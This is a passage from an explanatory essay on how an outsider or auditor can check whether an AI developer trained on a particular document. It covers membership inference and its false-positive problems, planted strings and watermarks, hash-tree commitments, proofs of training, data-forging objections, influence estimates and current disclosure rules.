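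Items repeated in the training data are much easier to detect. For scientific papers, the detection rate rose from 6 per cent with one copy to 14 per cent with two, 41 per cent with four and 79 per cent with eight. These figures are rough because each comes from only about 100 pairs.

### When most of the alarms are false

Even a test with a very low false-positive rate can be wrong most of the time. Suppose a company holds a million items and trained on 1 per cent of them against their owners' wishes. A test detects 5 per cent of those items, at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent:

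| | Used against consent | Not used | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 500 | 990 | 1,490 |
| Not flagged | 9,500 | 989,010 | 998,510 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only about a third of the flagged items were used in training. The example also assumes a higher detection rate than Banaei and colleagues found, which was 0.19 per cent at this false-positive rate. At their detection rate, the test would flag 19 items correctly and 990 wrongly. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) likewise found that, for models that didn't overfit their training data, LiRA's flags became much less reliable under realistic base rates.

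How strongly a positive result suggests that an item was used in training depends on the starting odds as well as the test. A positive result here multiplies the odds by 5/0.1, or 50. If the teacher has no other reason for suspicion and starts from a probability of 1 per cent, the result raises it to 34 per cent. But if the society's server logs show the company's training crawler collecting C after she refused, she might start from even odds, and the same result would raise the probability to 98 per cent. Membership inference is therefore much more useful for supporting other evidence than for searching for violations.

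### Can an outsider know the false-positive rate?

That calculation assumes the teacher knows that the false-positive rate is 0.1 per cent. Zhang and colleagues argue that she can't know this, and that membership inference therefore can't prove that a company trained on a particular item. To measure the rate for letter C, she would need versions of the company's model trained on everything except C. She doesn't know what the rest of the data was, and couldn't afford the training if she did. She could try using other texts as a substitute, but each choice has a problem:

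- Letters from after the model's training ended differ from C in date, topic and style, and the model may give them lower scores for those reasons.
- Letters from just before and just after the cutoff are more alike, but they are only a fair comparison for a letter of about the same date. The company may also have misstated the cutoff, or crawled the site long before it.
- Unpublished drafts of C resemble it closely, but publishing C may have affected other texts in the training data.

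Zhang and colleagues illustrate the last problem with Harry Potter. Suppose J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random from a list that also included "Leo Osborne". A model that was never trained on the books would still give the published text a higher probability than the same text with the name Leo Osborne, because so many other web pages mention Harry Potter.

The argument seems right for commercial models. Banaei and colleagues could measure a false-positive rate because they knew the training data and could repeat the training, but someone with that much access could simply search for C in the data. Zhang and colleagues do accept extraction of a long, unusual passage as proof.

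### The niece's copy

A test can also mistake an untrained item for a trained one when the two are similar. Rezaei and Liu (2022) found in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* that this happens often. In *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the problem using 200 news articles that had appeared on the web in slightly different versions. They continued training many copies of a model with 2.8 billion weights, with and without the exact article and its near-duplicates.

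The test's threshold was set to give a 1 per cent false-positive rate when the training data contained neither the article nor its near-duplicates. When the data contained only the near-duplicates, the test wrongly flagged 99.7 per cent of the articles as used in training. Running a standard duplicate filter and retraining the model did not solve the problem, because less similar versions stayed in the data. Paraphrases that shared almost no word sequences with the article caused far fewer false positives, at 10 per cent with a threshold set for 5 per cent.

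The test was very sensitive in this experiment because further training on a small dataset leaves a much stronger trace than a single appearance in a huge one does. The test would probably flag fewer near-duplicates in a large commercial model, where it also misses most items that were used in training. The teacher still can't tell from the score alone whether the company trained on the society's page or on the niece's copy.

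How much this matters depends on her complaint. A positive result is still good evidence that the model trained on C or something very close to it. Liu and colleagues could detect near-duplicates with an AUC of 0.98. If she wanted no model to learn from her words, that may be enough. If she accuses the company of ignoring the refusal on the society's website, the company can reply that it found the text on the niece's site, which had no refusal.

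### Testing a whole collection

*Dataset inference* asks whether a developer trained on a collection, and combines the weak evidence from many items. The number of pairs needed depends on how large the average difference between trained and untrained items is, compared with how much that difference varies from pair to pair. If d is the first divided by the second, then

pairs needed ≈ (2.49/d)²

The constant 2.49 gives an 80 per cent chance of detection at a 5 per cent false-positive rate. With their ideal reference model, Banaei and colleagues measured a d of 0.71, which gives 13 pairs. Weaker references need more:

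| Reference model | AUC for one item | Matched pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| The published model from before this stage of training | 0.603 | 87 |
| A model trained on the original data in a different order | 0.745 | 14 |
| The original model, with the same data order | 0.767 | 13 |

Testing audio models can require many more samples. In *Membership and Dataset Inference Attacks on Large Audio Generative Models*, Proboszcz, Korszun and colleagues (2025) needed 20 samples for a model trained on a small dataset, but 300 to 900 for three others. They point out that a single artist often doesn't have that many.

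The comparison items also have to be the same kind of text as the items being tested. Banaei and colleagues compared 13 scientific papers that the model had never trained on with question-and-answer posts. The test wrongly reported that the model had trained on the papers more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Training on other papers had led the model to assign higher probability to all scientific papers, and this effect was larger than that of training on a particular paper. Adding more papers wouldn't help, because they would all have the same bias.

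The history society could prepare for such a test by sorting its letters into similar pairs, flipping a coin to decide which letter of each pair to publish, and keeping the other private for comparison. Quotations from the published letters could still bias the result, as in the Harry Potter example. A positive result would show only that the company had trained on part of the collection, and that part might not include C.

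### Planted strings and the rank test

Planting a randomly chosen string solves the problem of finding a fair comparison. Before the society publishes C, its software generates 1,000 random strings, picks one at random and hides it in the page's code. The society keeps the other 999 private. After the company releases a model, the society ranks all 1,000 strings from most to least probable under the model. The private strings serve as controls, as in the conformal test for memorisation, so the p-value is the planted string's rank divided by 1,000, or 0.001 if it ranks first.

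The society doesn't need to know anything about the training data or retrain the model. Zhang and colleagues require only that the string was chosen at random and did not influence other text, so it should be meaningless and hidden from readers.

The test limits false accusations, but it may miss most real cases, because a string that appears only once may leave too faint a trace. The society could strengthen the trace by putting the same string on all its pages, but a positive result would then no longer point to C. A string used only on C's page is more informative. It would also help distinguish that page from the niece's copy, because she wouldn't type out a hidden string, though a program that copied the page's code would copy the string too.

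A marker has to be planted before the company collects the page. In *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models*, Rossi, Marek and colleagues (2026) instead use random strings already in many documents, such as shortened web addresses and the digital fingerprints of files. Anyone who knows how these strings are generated can produce new ones for comparison.

Rossi and colleagues correctly detected training in all 31 combinations of model and collection they tried, at p-values below 0.01, using 100 such identifiers from each collection and 127 new ones for each identifier. They had no false alarms in seven checks on data that the models hadn't trained on, but that is too few to confirm a low false-positive rate. The new identifiers must follow the original format exactly, because even a mismatch in capitalisation can cause false alarms. The method suits software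 documentation better than family letters, which seldom contain such identifiers.

### Watermarks in the wording

A *text watermark* puts the random choice into the wording. The owner has a model paraphrase each document, favouring the words that a secret key picks out from the vocabulary at each point. A model trained on enough of this text becomes slightly more likely to use the words that the key favours. The owner then ranks the real key against other random keys, as the society ranks its strings.

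Kirchenbauer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2026), in *Watermarking for Proprietary Dataset Protection*, tested whether watermarks could reveal training use, with a model of 1.7 billion weights and 1,500 invented documents. The test worked perfectly when the watermarked text was frequent enough in the training data. At the lowest exposure, about 0.05 per cent of the training tokens, it did little better than guessing. In a training set of ten trillion tokens, that share would be 5 billion tokens, or roughly 7 million letters. Ordinary score-based tests did at least as well in most of the same trials, but they used comparison documents or reference models that an owner may not have.

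For the teacher there is a more basic objection, because an archive can't paraphrase a historical letter and still present it as the original. A news agency might be willing to do this with routine reports.

If a company paraphrases its training data, the rewriting would probably remove a random string altogether and should weaken a watermark too. Weinberg (2026), in *SIGIL*, proposes planting distinctive claims that would survive paraphrase, but the reported detection rates come from a simulation, and Weinberg didn't train any language models to check them. More generally, Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026), in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, found that a developer can weaken membership tests.

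### What a result establishes about letter C

The strongest positive result for a single letter is a high rank for a string that the society chose at random and used only on C's page. This is good evidence that the company trained on that page or on a copy that included the string. But if the society tests 20 models this way, it has a 2 per cent chance of getting at least one first place by luck, so it should report every test it ran. If a model reproduces a long passage exactly, that is also strong evidence of training on the text, but the passage could have come from the niece's copy. A high membership score supports only the weaker claim that the model may have trained on C or something close to it. A correct answer about the flood with search off shows only that the model learned the date or guessed it.

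A negative result is only weak evidence that an item wasn't used in training. In the example with a million items, an item that the test doesn't flag still has a 0.95 per cent chance of having been used, compared with 1 per cent before the test. A test that relies on a planted string can also miss real training, because later training weakens the string's trace. Documents that Banaei and colleagues inserted early in a training stage kept at most about 21 per cent of their initial effect by the end of it.

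Failing to extract a letter also doesn't show that a model didn't train on it. Of the 1,000 items that Hayes and colleagues' test ranked as most likely to be training items, 713 were. But extracting even the easiest of those would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90 per cent chance of success.

A company that respected the teacher's refusal therefore can't prove it by inviting her to query the model. Courts don't have to rely on such tests. Ertan and colleagues note that the judge in *Bartz v. Anthropic* relied on documents and the company's admissions about its training data, without any technical analysis of the model.

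## Records that let an auditor check each item

If the history society and the companies it deals with agree to an independent audit, the auditor can read their files, logs and training data, which the teacher could not do by questioning a chatbot. But access to billions of documents is of little use without records that link each letter to its permission and to everything done with it.

### One record for each letter

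A letter's record needs an identifier, the permission with its date and source, every copy and derivative, and every use. If the teacher signed her form on 3 March 2026, the society's records might look like this by the summer:

| Letter | Allowed uses | Copies and derivatives | Uses so far | Evidence that the society kept to the permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Storage | Scan, backup | Monthly backups | No entry for A in any index, and only the backup program has opened the file |
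| B | Storage, retrieval | As for A, plus index passages and embeddings | Shown to 41 visitors | No passage from B in the logged inputs to the model |
| C | Storage, retrieval, summarisation | As for B, plus two saved summaries and the model company's logs | Input for 12 answers | Neither C nor its summaries in any training set |
| D | All four | As for C, plus a training file and a trained model | One training run, on 9 May | A signed form older than the run |

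The society should add changes to the record and never overwrite it. If the teacher withdraws D in June, the auditor must still be able to see that training in May was allowed. Each summary also needs its own record, so that the auditor can trace C to its summaries, and each summary to any study questions written from it.

For D, the auditor only has to find a form and compare two dates. For the other letters, the auditor has to check that something didn't happen, and gaps in the logs weaken that check. An employee who copies letter A onto a memory stick, for example, leaves no log entry. The society can make unlogged copying harder by encrypting the letters and keeping the key in a single program that logs every request.

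It can also make the log hard to rewrite. Each new entry includes a short fingerprint of the previous one, and the society sends the latest fingerprint to the auditor once a week. If someone later deletes an entry from March, the fingerprints after it no longer match.

### Committing to a training set

A *hash function* calculates these fingerprints. SHA-256, a common one, turns any text into 256 bits. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and SHA-256 was designed so that nobody could find two texts that share one.

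A developer can combine the fingerprints of a whole training set into one by building a *hash tree*, also called a Merkle tree. Take a training set of four texts, the last of which is letter D, and write H for the hash function:

h₁ = H(text 1), h₂ = H(text 2), h₃ = H(text 3), h₄ = H(letter D)

root = H( H(h₁, h₂), H(h₃, h₄) )

The developer publishes the root before training. To prove later that D is in the set, the developer gives the auditor h₃ and H(h₁, h₂). The auditor calculates h₄ from D, combines it with these two hashes and checks that the result equals the published root. This doesn't let the auditor read the other three texts.

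A proof of inclusion grows by one hash each time the training set doubles. For 2⁴⁰ items, or about 1.1 trillion, it needs 40 hashes, or 1,280 bytes.

The tree can also cover permissions. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a design in which each fingerprint at the bottom of the tree covers an item together with its source, its licence and a digest of how the developer processed it. If the developer changed D's licence afterwards, the root would change.

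### Proving that a letter is absent

The teacher needs proof that C is not in the tree. An ordinary hash tree can't provide this, because C could be anywhere in it. The developer can provide it by sorting the items by fingerprint before building the tree. If C's fingerprint is 500, the developer can show that two neighbouring places in the tree hold 487 and 519, so C is absent. This takes two proofs of inclusion, or at most 80 hashes.

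It works only if the whole tree is in order. Otherwise, a dishonest developer could put C at the far end. The auditor can check the order by reading all the fingerprints once, about 35 terabytes for 2⁴⁰ items. The developer must also sort by a fingerprint of the text alone. If the fingerprint also covered the source, the developer could hide C by recording a different source for it.

This proof doesn't detect near-duplicates. The niece's copy has an extra word, "morning", so its fingerprint is unrelated to C's. The developer could therefore prove that C is absent from a training set that includes the niece's copy.

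Building the tree from short passages would partly solve this problem. A 500-word letter has 451 overlapping runs of 50 words, and adding one word in the middle breaks 49 of them, so the auditor would still find the other 402. A training set of ten trillion words has almost ten trillion such runs. Each proof would need only 44 hashes instead of 40, but the fingerprints would take up about 320 terabytes. The auditor would still miss a paraphrase or a translation.

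### Connecting the data to the model

A published root commits the developer to a list of items, but the developer could publish one list and train on another. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), which uses hash trees to track the value of training data, likewise distinguishes the integrity of a record from the correctness of the training.

*Proof of learning* is one way to connect the two. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) explain in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that the developer logs the weights at intervals during training, along with the data batches and settings used in between. An auditor picks a stretch of the log, repeats the training from the saved weights, and checks that the result is close to the next saved weights. It won't be identical, because different hardware rounds numbers slightly differently.

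Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, added a check that takes less computation. A model is temporarily better at predicting text it has just trained on, so the auditor can test whether each set of saved weights does unusually well on the batches that the log lists just before it. The auditor needs access to the data and the weights. Choi and colleagues accept that any check requiring much less computation than retraining will almost certainly miss a change of only a few items.

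That is a serious limitation for a single letter. Suppose an auditor repeats a random 1 per cent of all the training steps. If the developer secretly used C in 300 steps of the full run, the auditor has a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one. If the developer used C in a single step, the chance is only 1 per cent.

The newest working system has the same weakness. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) record a fingerprint of the data and a compact summary of the weights at every update, then replay a random 1 per cent of the updates. They detected secret additions, removals and substitutions almost every time, but these changes were large enough to poison a model, and so far larger than one letter. The system also relies on a scrambled program running on the developer's own machines, which Liu and Sharma assume the developer can't alter or imitate. Unless the auditor can see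 the training data, the system can't expose a developer who falsely claims to have left an item out.

Cryptographers want to remove the need for that access. A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces an auditor that a calculation was correct without revealing its private inputs. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes proofs of every training step from proofs of one property of the training or of the finished model. Proving every step is stronger because it leaves no unchecked step in which to hide C, but it is very slow. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that one such system, Kaizen, takes about 15 minutes per step for a small image-recognition network. At that speed, a million steps would take 28 years.

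With Liang and colleagues' method, the developer instead proves how well a finished model predicts text that the auditor chooses. The developer first commits to the weights, so it can't adjust them after seeing the text. If the auditor chose letter C, the proof would guarantee that the reported loss was correct, without revealing the weights. But the loss is only a membership score and has the same weaknesses as other such scores, and the proof doesn't cover the training data.

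*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes a design for the largest models. The developer would publish hash-tree roots for the dataset and the starting weights, and devices on the network would record traffic between the machines, so that nobody could fabricate a record of a run that never happened. The paper estimates that a working prototype is about three years away and lists 13 unsolved problems.

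| Method | What the auditor checks | Cost | One secret use of letter C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Saved weights against the declared data | From 1.3% more computation | Almost certainly missed |
| Liu and Sharma | 1% of updates | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory, for 2 billion weights | Caught about one time in 100 |
| Kaizen | Every step | About 15 minutes per step, for a small image model | Caught |
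| Liang and colleagues | The model's loss on chosen text | 41 to 131 seconds for the main operations, for 1.1 to 13 billion weights | Gives only a membership score |
| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | Steps that the auditor picks | Estimated 2 to 10% more, for 405 billion weights | Depends on how many steps the auditor picks |

Another system, ZkAudit, might help with near-duplicates. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), the developer commits to the data and the weights, proves that training on that data produced those weights, and then answers auditors' queries. An auditor could ask whether any item shares a run of 50 words with C. But ZkAudit also depends on a proof of training, which nobody can yet produce at the scale of a commercial language model.

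### Can a developer forge the record?

Thudi and colleagues raise a more basic objection. A training step depends only on the average of the slopes in a batch, and different batches can have the same average. Suppose that for one weight, letter C has a slope of 5 and the other letter in its batch has a slope of 1. Two other letters with slopes of 2 and 4 would move the weight by the same amount. A developer who had trained on C could therefore look for a batch without C that has nearly the same effect, and log that batch instead.

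With real models, the averages have to match for millions or billions of weights at once, but Thudi and colleagues still found substitutes that came close on standard models. They conclude that nobody can prove an item was left out of training by inspecting the weights, or even the sequence of weights during training. A developer can only show that it followed a procedure designed for outside inspection.

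In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) reply that the known forgeries wouldn't fool a careful auditor. They measured how much the weights differ when someone honestly repeats a training step, and found that forged batches often produced errors several orders of magnitude larger. An auditor who sets the tolerance to match the honest differences would therefore reject those forgeries. They also cite Baluta and colleagues, who argue that an auditor with the original hardware and software should accept no error.

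Theoretical work supports the same conclusion. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) derives limits on how many alternative data points could produce nearly the same update, and finds that such points are rare. The analysis covers only one replacement in one step, so a developer might have more success by spreading a forgery over many steps. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes defences against two known ways of choosing substitute batches.

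The best answer is to fix the record before training. To forge a batch, the developer has to know what effect the real one had and then search for another with a matching effect. If the developer has already published the root of the dataset, the order of the batches and the random starting weights, it is too late to substitute another batch. The objection therefore holds for a finished model and for logs written afterwards, but it is much weaker against commitments made in advance. Those commitments have to go back to the random weights, because otherwise the developer could start from an older model that had trained on C and keep a record that shows no use of C from then on.

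Repeating the step confirms which text the developer used, but not whose website it came from, so the developer could still forge the record of its source. If the niece's copy of C is identical to the society's, the two have exactly the same effect on the weights. If the complaint is that a crawler ignored the society's refusal, the auditor needs the crawler's logs.

### From an answer back to the data

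An auditor may also start from the other end, with a chatbot's answer about the flood, and ask which items it came from.

The simplest method is to search the training data for the words in a model's answer. Ai2's OLMoTrace, released in 2025, does this for the institute's OLMo models, whose training data is public. It finds long passages in an answer that occur word for word in the data and shows the documents that contain them. The search takes seconds because the software keeps an alphabetical index of every position in the data. Each comparison rules out half of the remaining positions, so searching four trillion positions takes about 42 comparisons.

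A match doesn't show that the item caused the answer, since the words may come from another copy or be a common phrase. To show that it did, the auditor would need to know what the model would have written without the item. A model can also paraphrase an item, so the lack of a match doesn't show that the item wasn't used.

*Influence estimates* try to answer the causal question without retraining. Let g(item) be the slopes of the loss on a training item, one for each weight, and g(answer) the slopes of the loss on the answer. Then

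influence = g(answer) · H⁻¹ g(item)

Here H is a table of how the slopes change as the weights change, not the hash function. The score is high if adjusting the weights to fit the letter also makes the answer more likely. H has a row and a column for every weight, so for a model with a billion weights it would hold 10¹⁸ numbers, and researchers have to approximate it.

The estimates are also unreliable for reasons that more computing power wouldn't fix. Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (*Prototype Language Models*, 2026) point out that the formula assumes a simpler kind of training than language models receive. The scores can disagree with the results of actually retraining without the item, and they can change with the order of the data. Averaging over many training runs would help, but would cost too much.

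Ley and colleagues therefore changed the model. In their design, PRISM, the last list of numbers before the model chooses a word, z, is a sum of a few *prototypes* and a remainder:

z = a₁p₁ + a₂p₂ + … + r

Training keeps each prototype p close to the lists the model produces for a group of similar passages. The numbers a measure how strongly each prototype contributes, and r is whatever the prototypes don't explain. After "The flood reached the mill on", one active prototype might represent passages in which a weekday comes next, and another might represent reports of bad weather. For every position in the training data, the software can save a short note of which prototypes were active, then use these notes to estimate influence.

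The PRISM models had 130 million to 1.6 billion weights and were trained on up to 50 billion tokens. Their average scores were at most 2.5 percentage points below those of ordinary models of the same size. Estimating influence was about 470 times faster than with EK-FAC, a standard method, in a test on a model with 124 million weights trained on simple children's stories. The short notes kept about 80 per cent of the training sequences that a fuller calculation within PRISM had ranked in the top 5 per cent.

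This is faster, but it doesn't provide a record for each item. A prototype represents a neighbourhood of passages, and letter C would be one of a great many in it. The rest of the model is unchanged, so C also affects weights that the method ignores. EK-FAC is only an estimate, and Ley and colleagues don't treat it as the truth.

Even a perfect measure of influence could mislead the auditor about consent. Suppose the training data includes both the society's copy of C and the niece's. If the company retrained without one copy, the model would still learn the day from the other, so each copy would have an influence close to zero even though the company used both. The teacher refused permission for the use itself, whether or not it affected a particular answer, so proof that C is in the training data is better evidence for her complaint than any influence score. Influence matters more for other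 questions, such as how to divide payments among authors.

### What developers have to disclose today

Current rules require far less than this. The EU's AI Act makes providers of general-purpose models publish a summary of their training content, using a template that the European Commission released in July 2025. Providers must give the main types of data, name the large public datasets and list the top tenth of crawled web domains by amount of content, or fewer if the company is small. A local history society would almost certainly not be on the list, and even if it were, the teacher would learn nothing about any single page.

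Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, sort disclosures by what they reveal, from descriptions of the data, to *membership access*, which gives a yes or no answer about one document, to access to part or all of the data. They argue that someone who wants to know whether a model was trained on their material needs at least membership access, and they found no policy that required it. They add that checking the answers would require access to the data itself. A hash tree could reduce that problem because the developer would have to prove each answer.

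Enforcement is uneven as well. The Commission has been able to fine providers over their summaries since August 2026. California's law on training data, AB 2013, sets no standard format and names no enforcement agency. Shen and colleagues expect it to be enforced through the state's unfair competition law, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation.

Under Keller and Thomson's draft vocabulary for the IETF, a company that follows training preferences must also pass them on when it distributes the model. It can report the full range of preferences attached to the training items or state which uses of the model are consistent with them. Otherwise, someone who bought a model trained on letter B under the exception for search might not know about that limit and could use the model for something else.

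The working group hasn't decided whether to keep the clause. Even if it does, an auditor couldn't use a statement about permitted uses to find out which items went into the model. The group can't easily go further, because its charter, published on the IETF page *AI Preferences (aipref)*, excludes auditing and other transparency measures for AI training, as well as registries of preferences.

### Trade secrets and privacy

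Developers object that their choice of data is a trade secret. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) notes that they may hesitate to hand over training logs that include the weights. A less respectable reason for secrecy is that disclosure can help copyright owners sue. Shen and colleagues think a developer may rationally choose not to disclose if the penalties for silence are small and those for infringement are large.

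Trade secrets are a good reason not to publish the whole dataset, but a weak reason to refuse a question about one letter, because a proof that C is absent reveals only two unreadable fingerprints and roughly how large the dataset is. A competitor could learn more by asking about a million documents, so a developer would need to limit the number of queries. For broader checks, an auditor could send a program to the data and receive only its result. In a demonstration of this kind described in Lawfare, the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic showed how the parties could inspect the code together.

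Privacy is harder to protect, because a stranger can learn from the same proof that reassures the teacher. Suppose a company trains a model on letters sent to a tuberculosis charity. Anyone with a copy of the sister's letter could ask whether it is in the set, and a yes would reveal that she had sent it to the charity. If an item is as short as a telephone number, a stranger could try every possibility.

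The usual protection is to add a long random number to each item before calculating its fingerprint. The society could give the teacher the numbers for her letters, so that only she and the auditor could ask about those letters. If she later wanted every trace of C erased, the society could delete its number, and nobody could connect the remaining fingerprint with her letter. This doesn't work well for a page that a crawler collected, because the company would choose the number and the teacher wouldn't know it, so she would have to rely on the auditor to search for C.

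The society's own logs need similar care. To show that it only displayed letter B, the society has to record each time it did so, but the auditor doesn't need to know which visitor was reading about an adoption.
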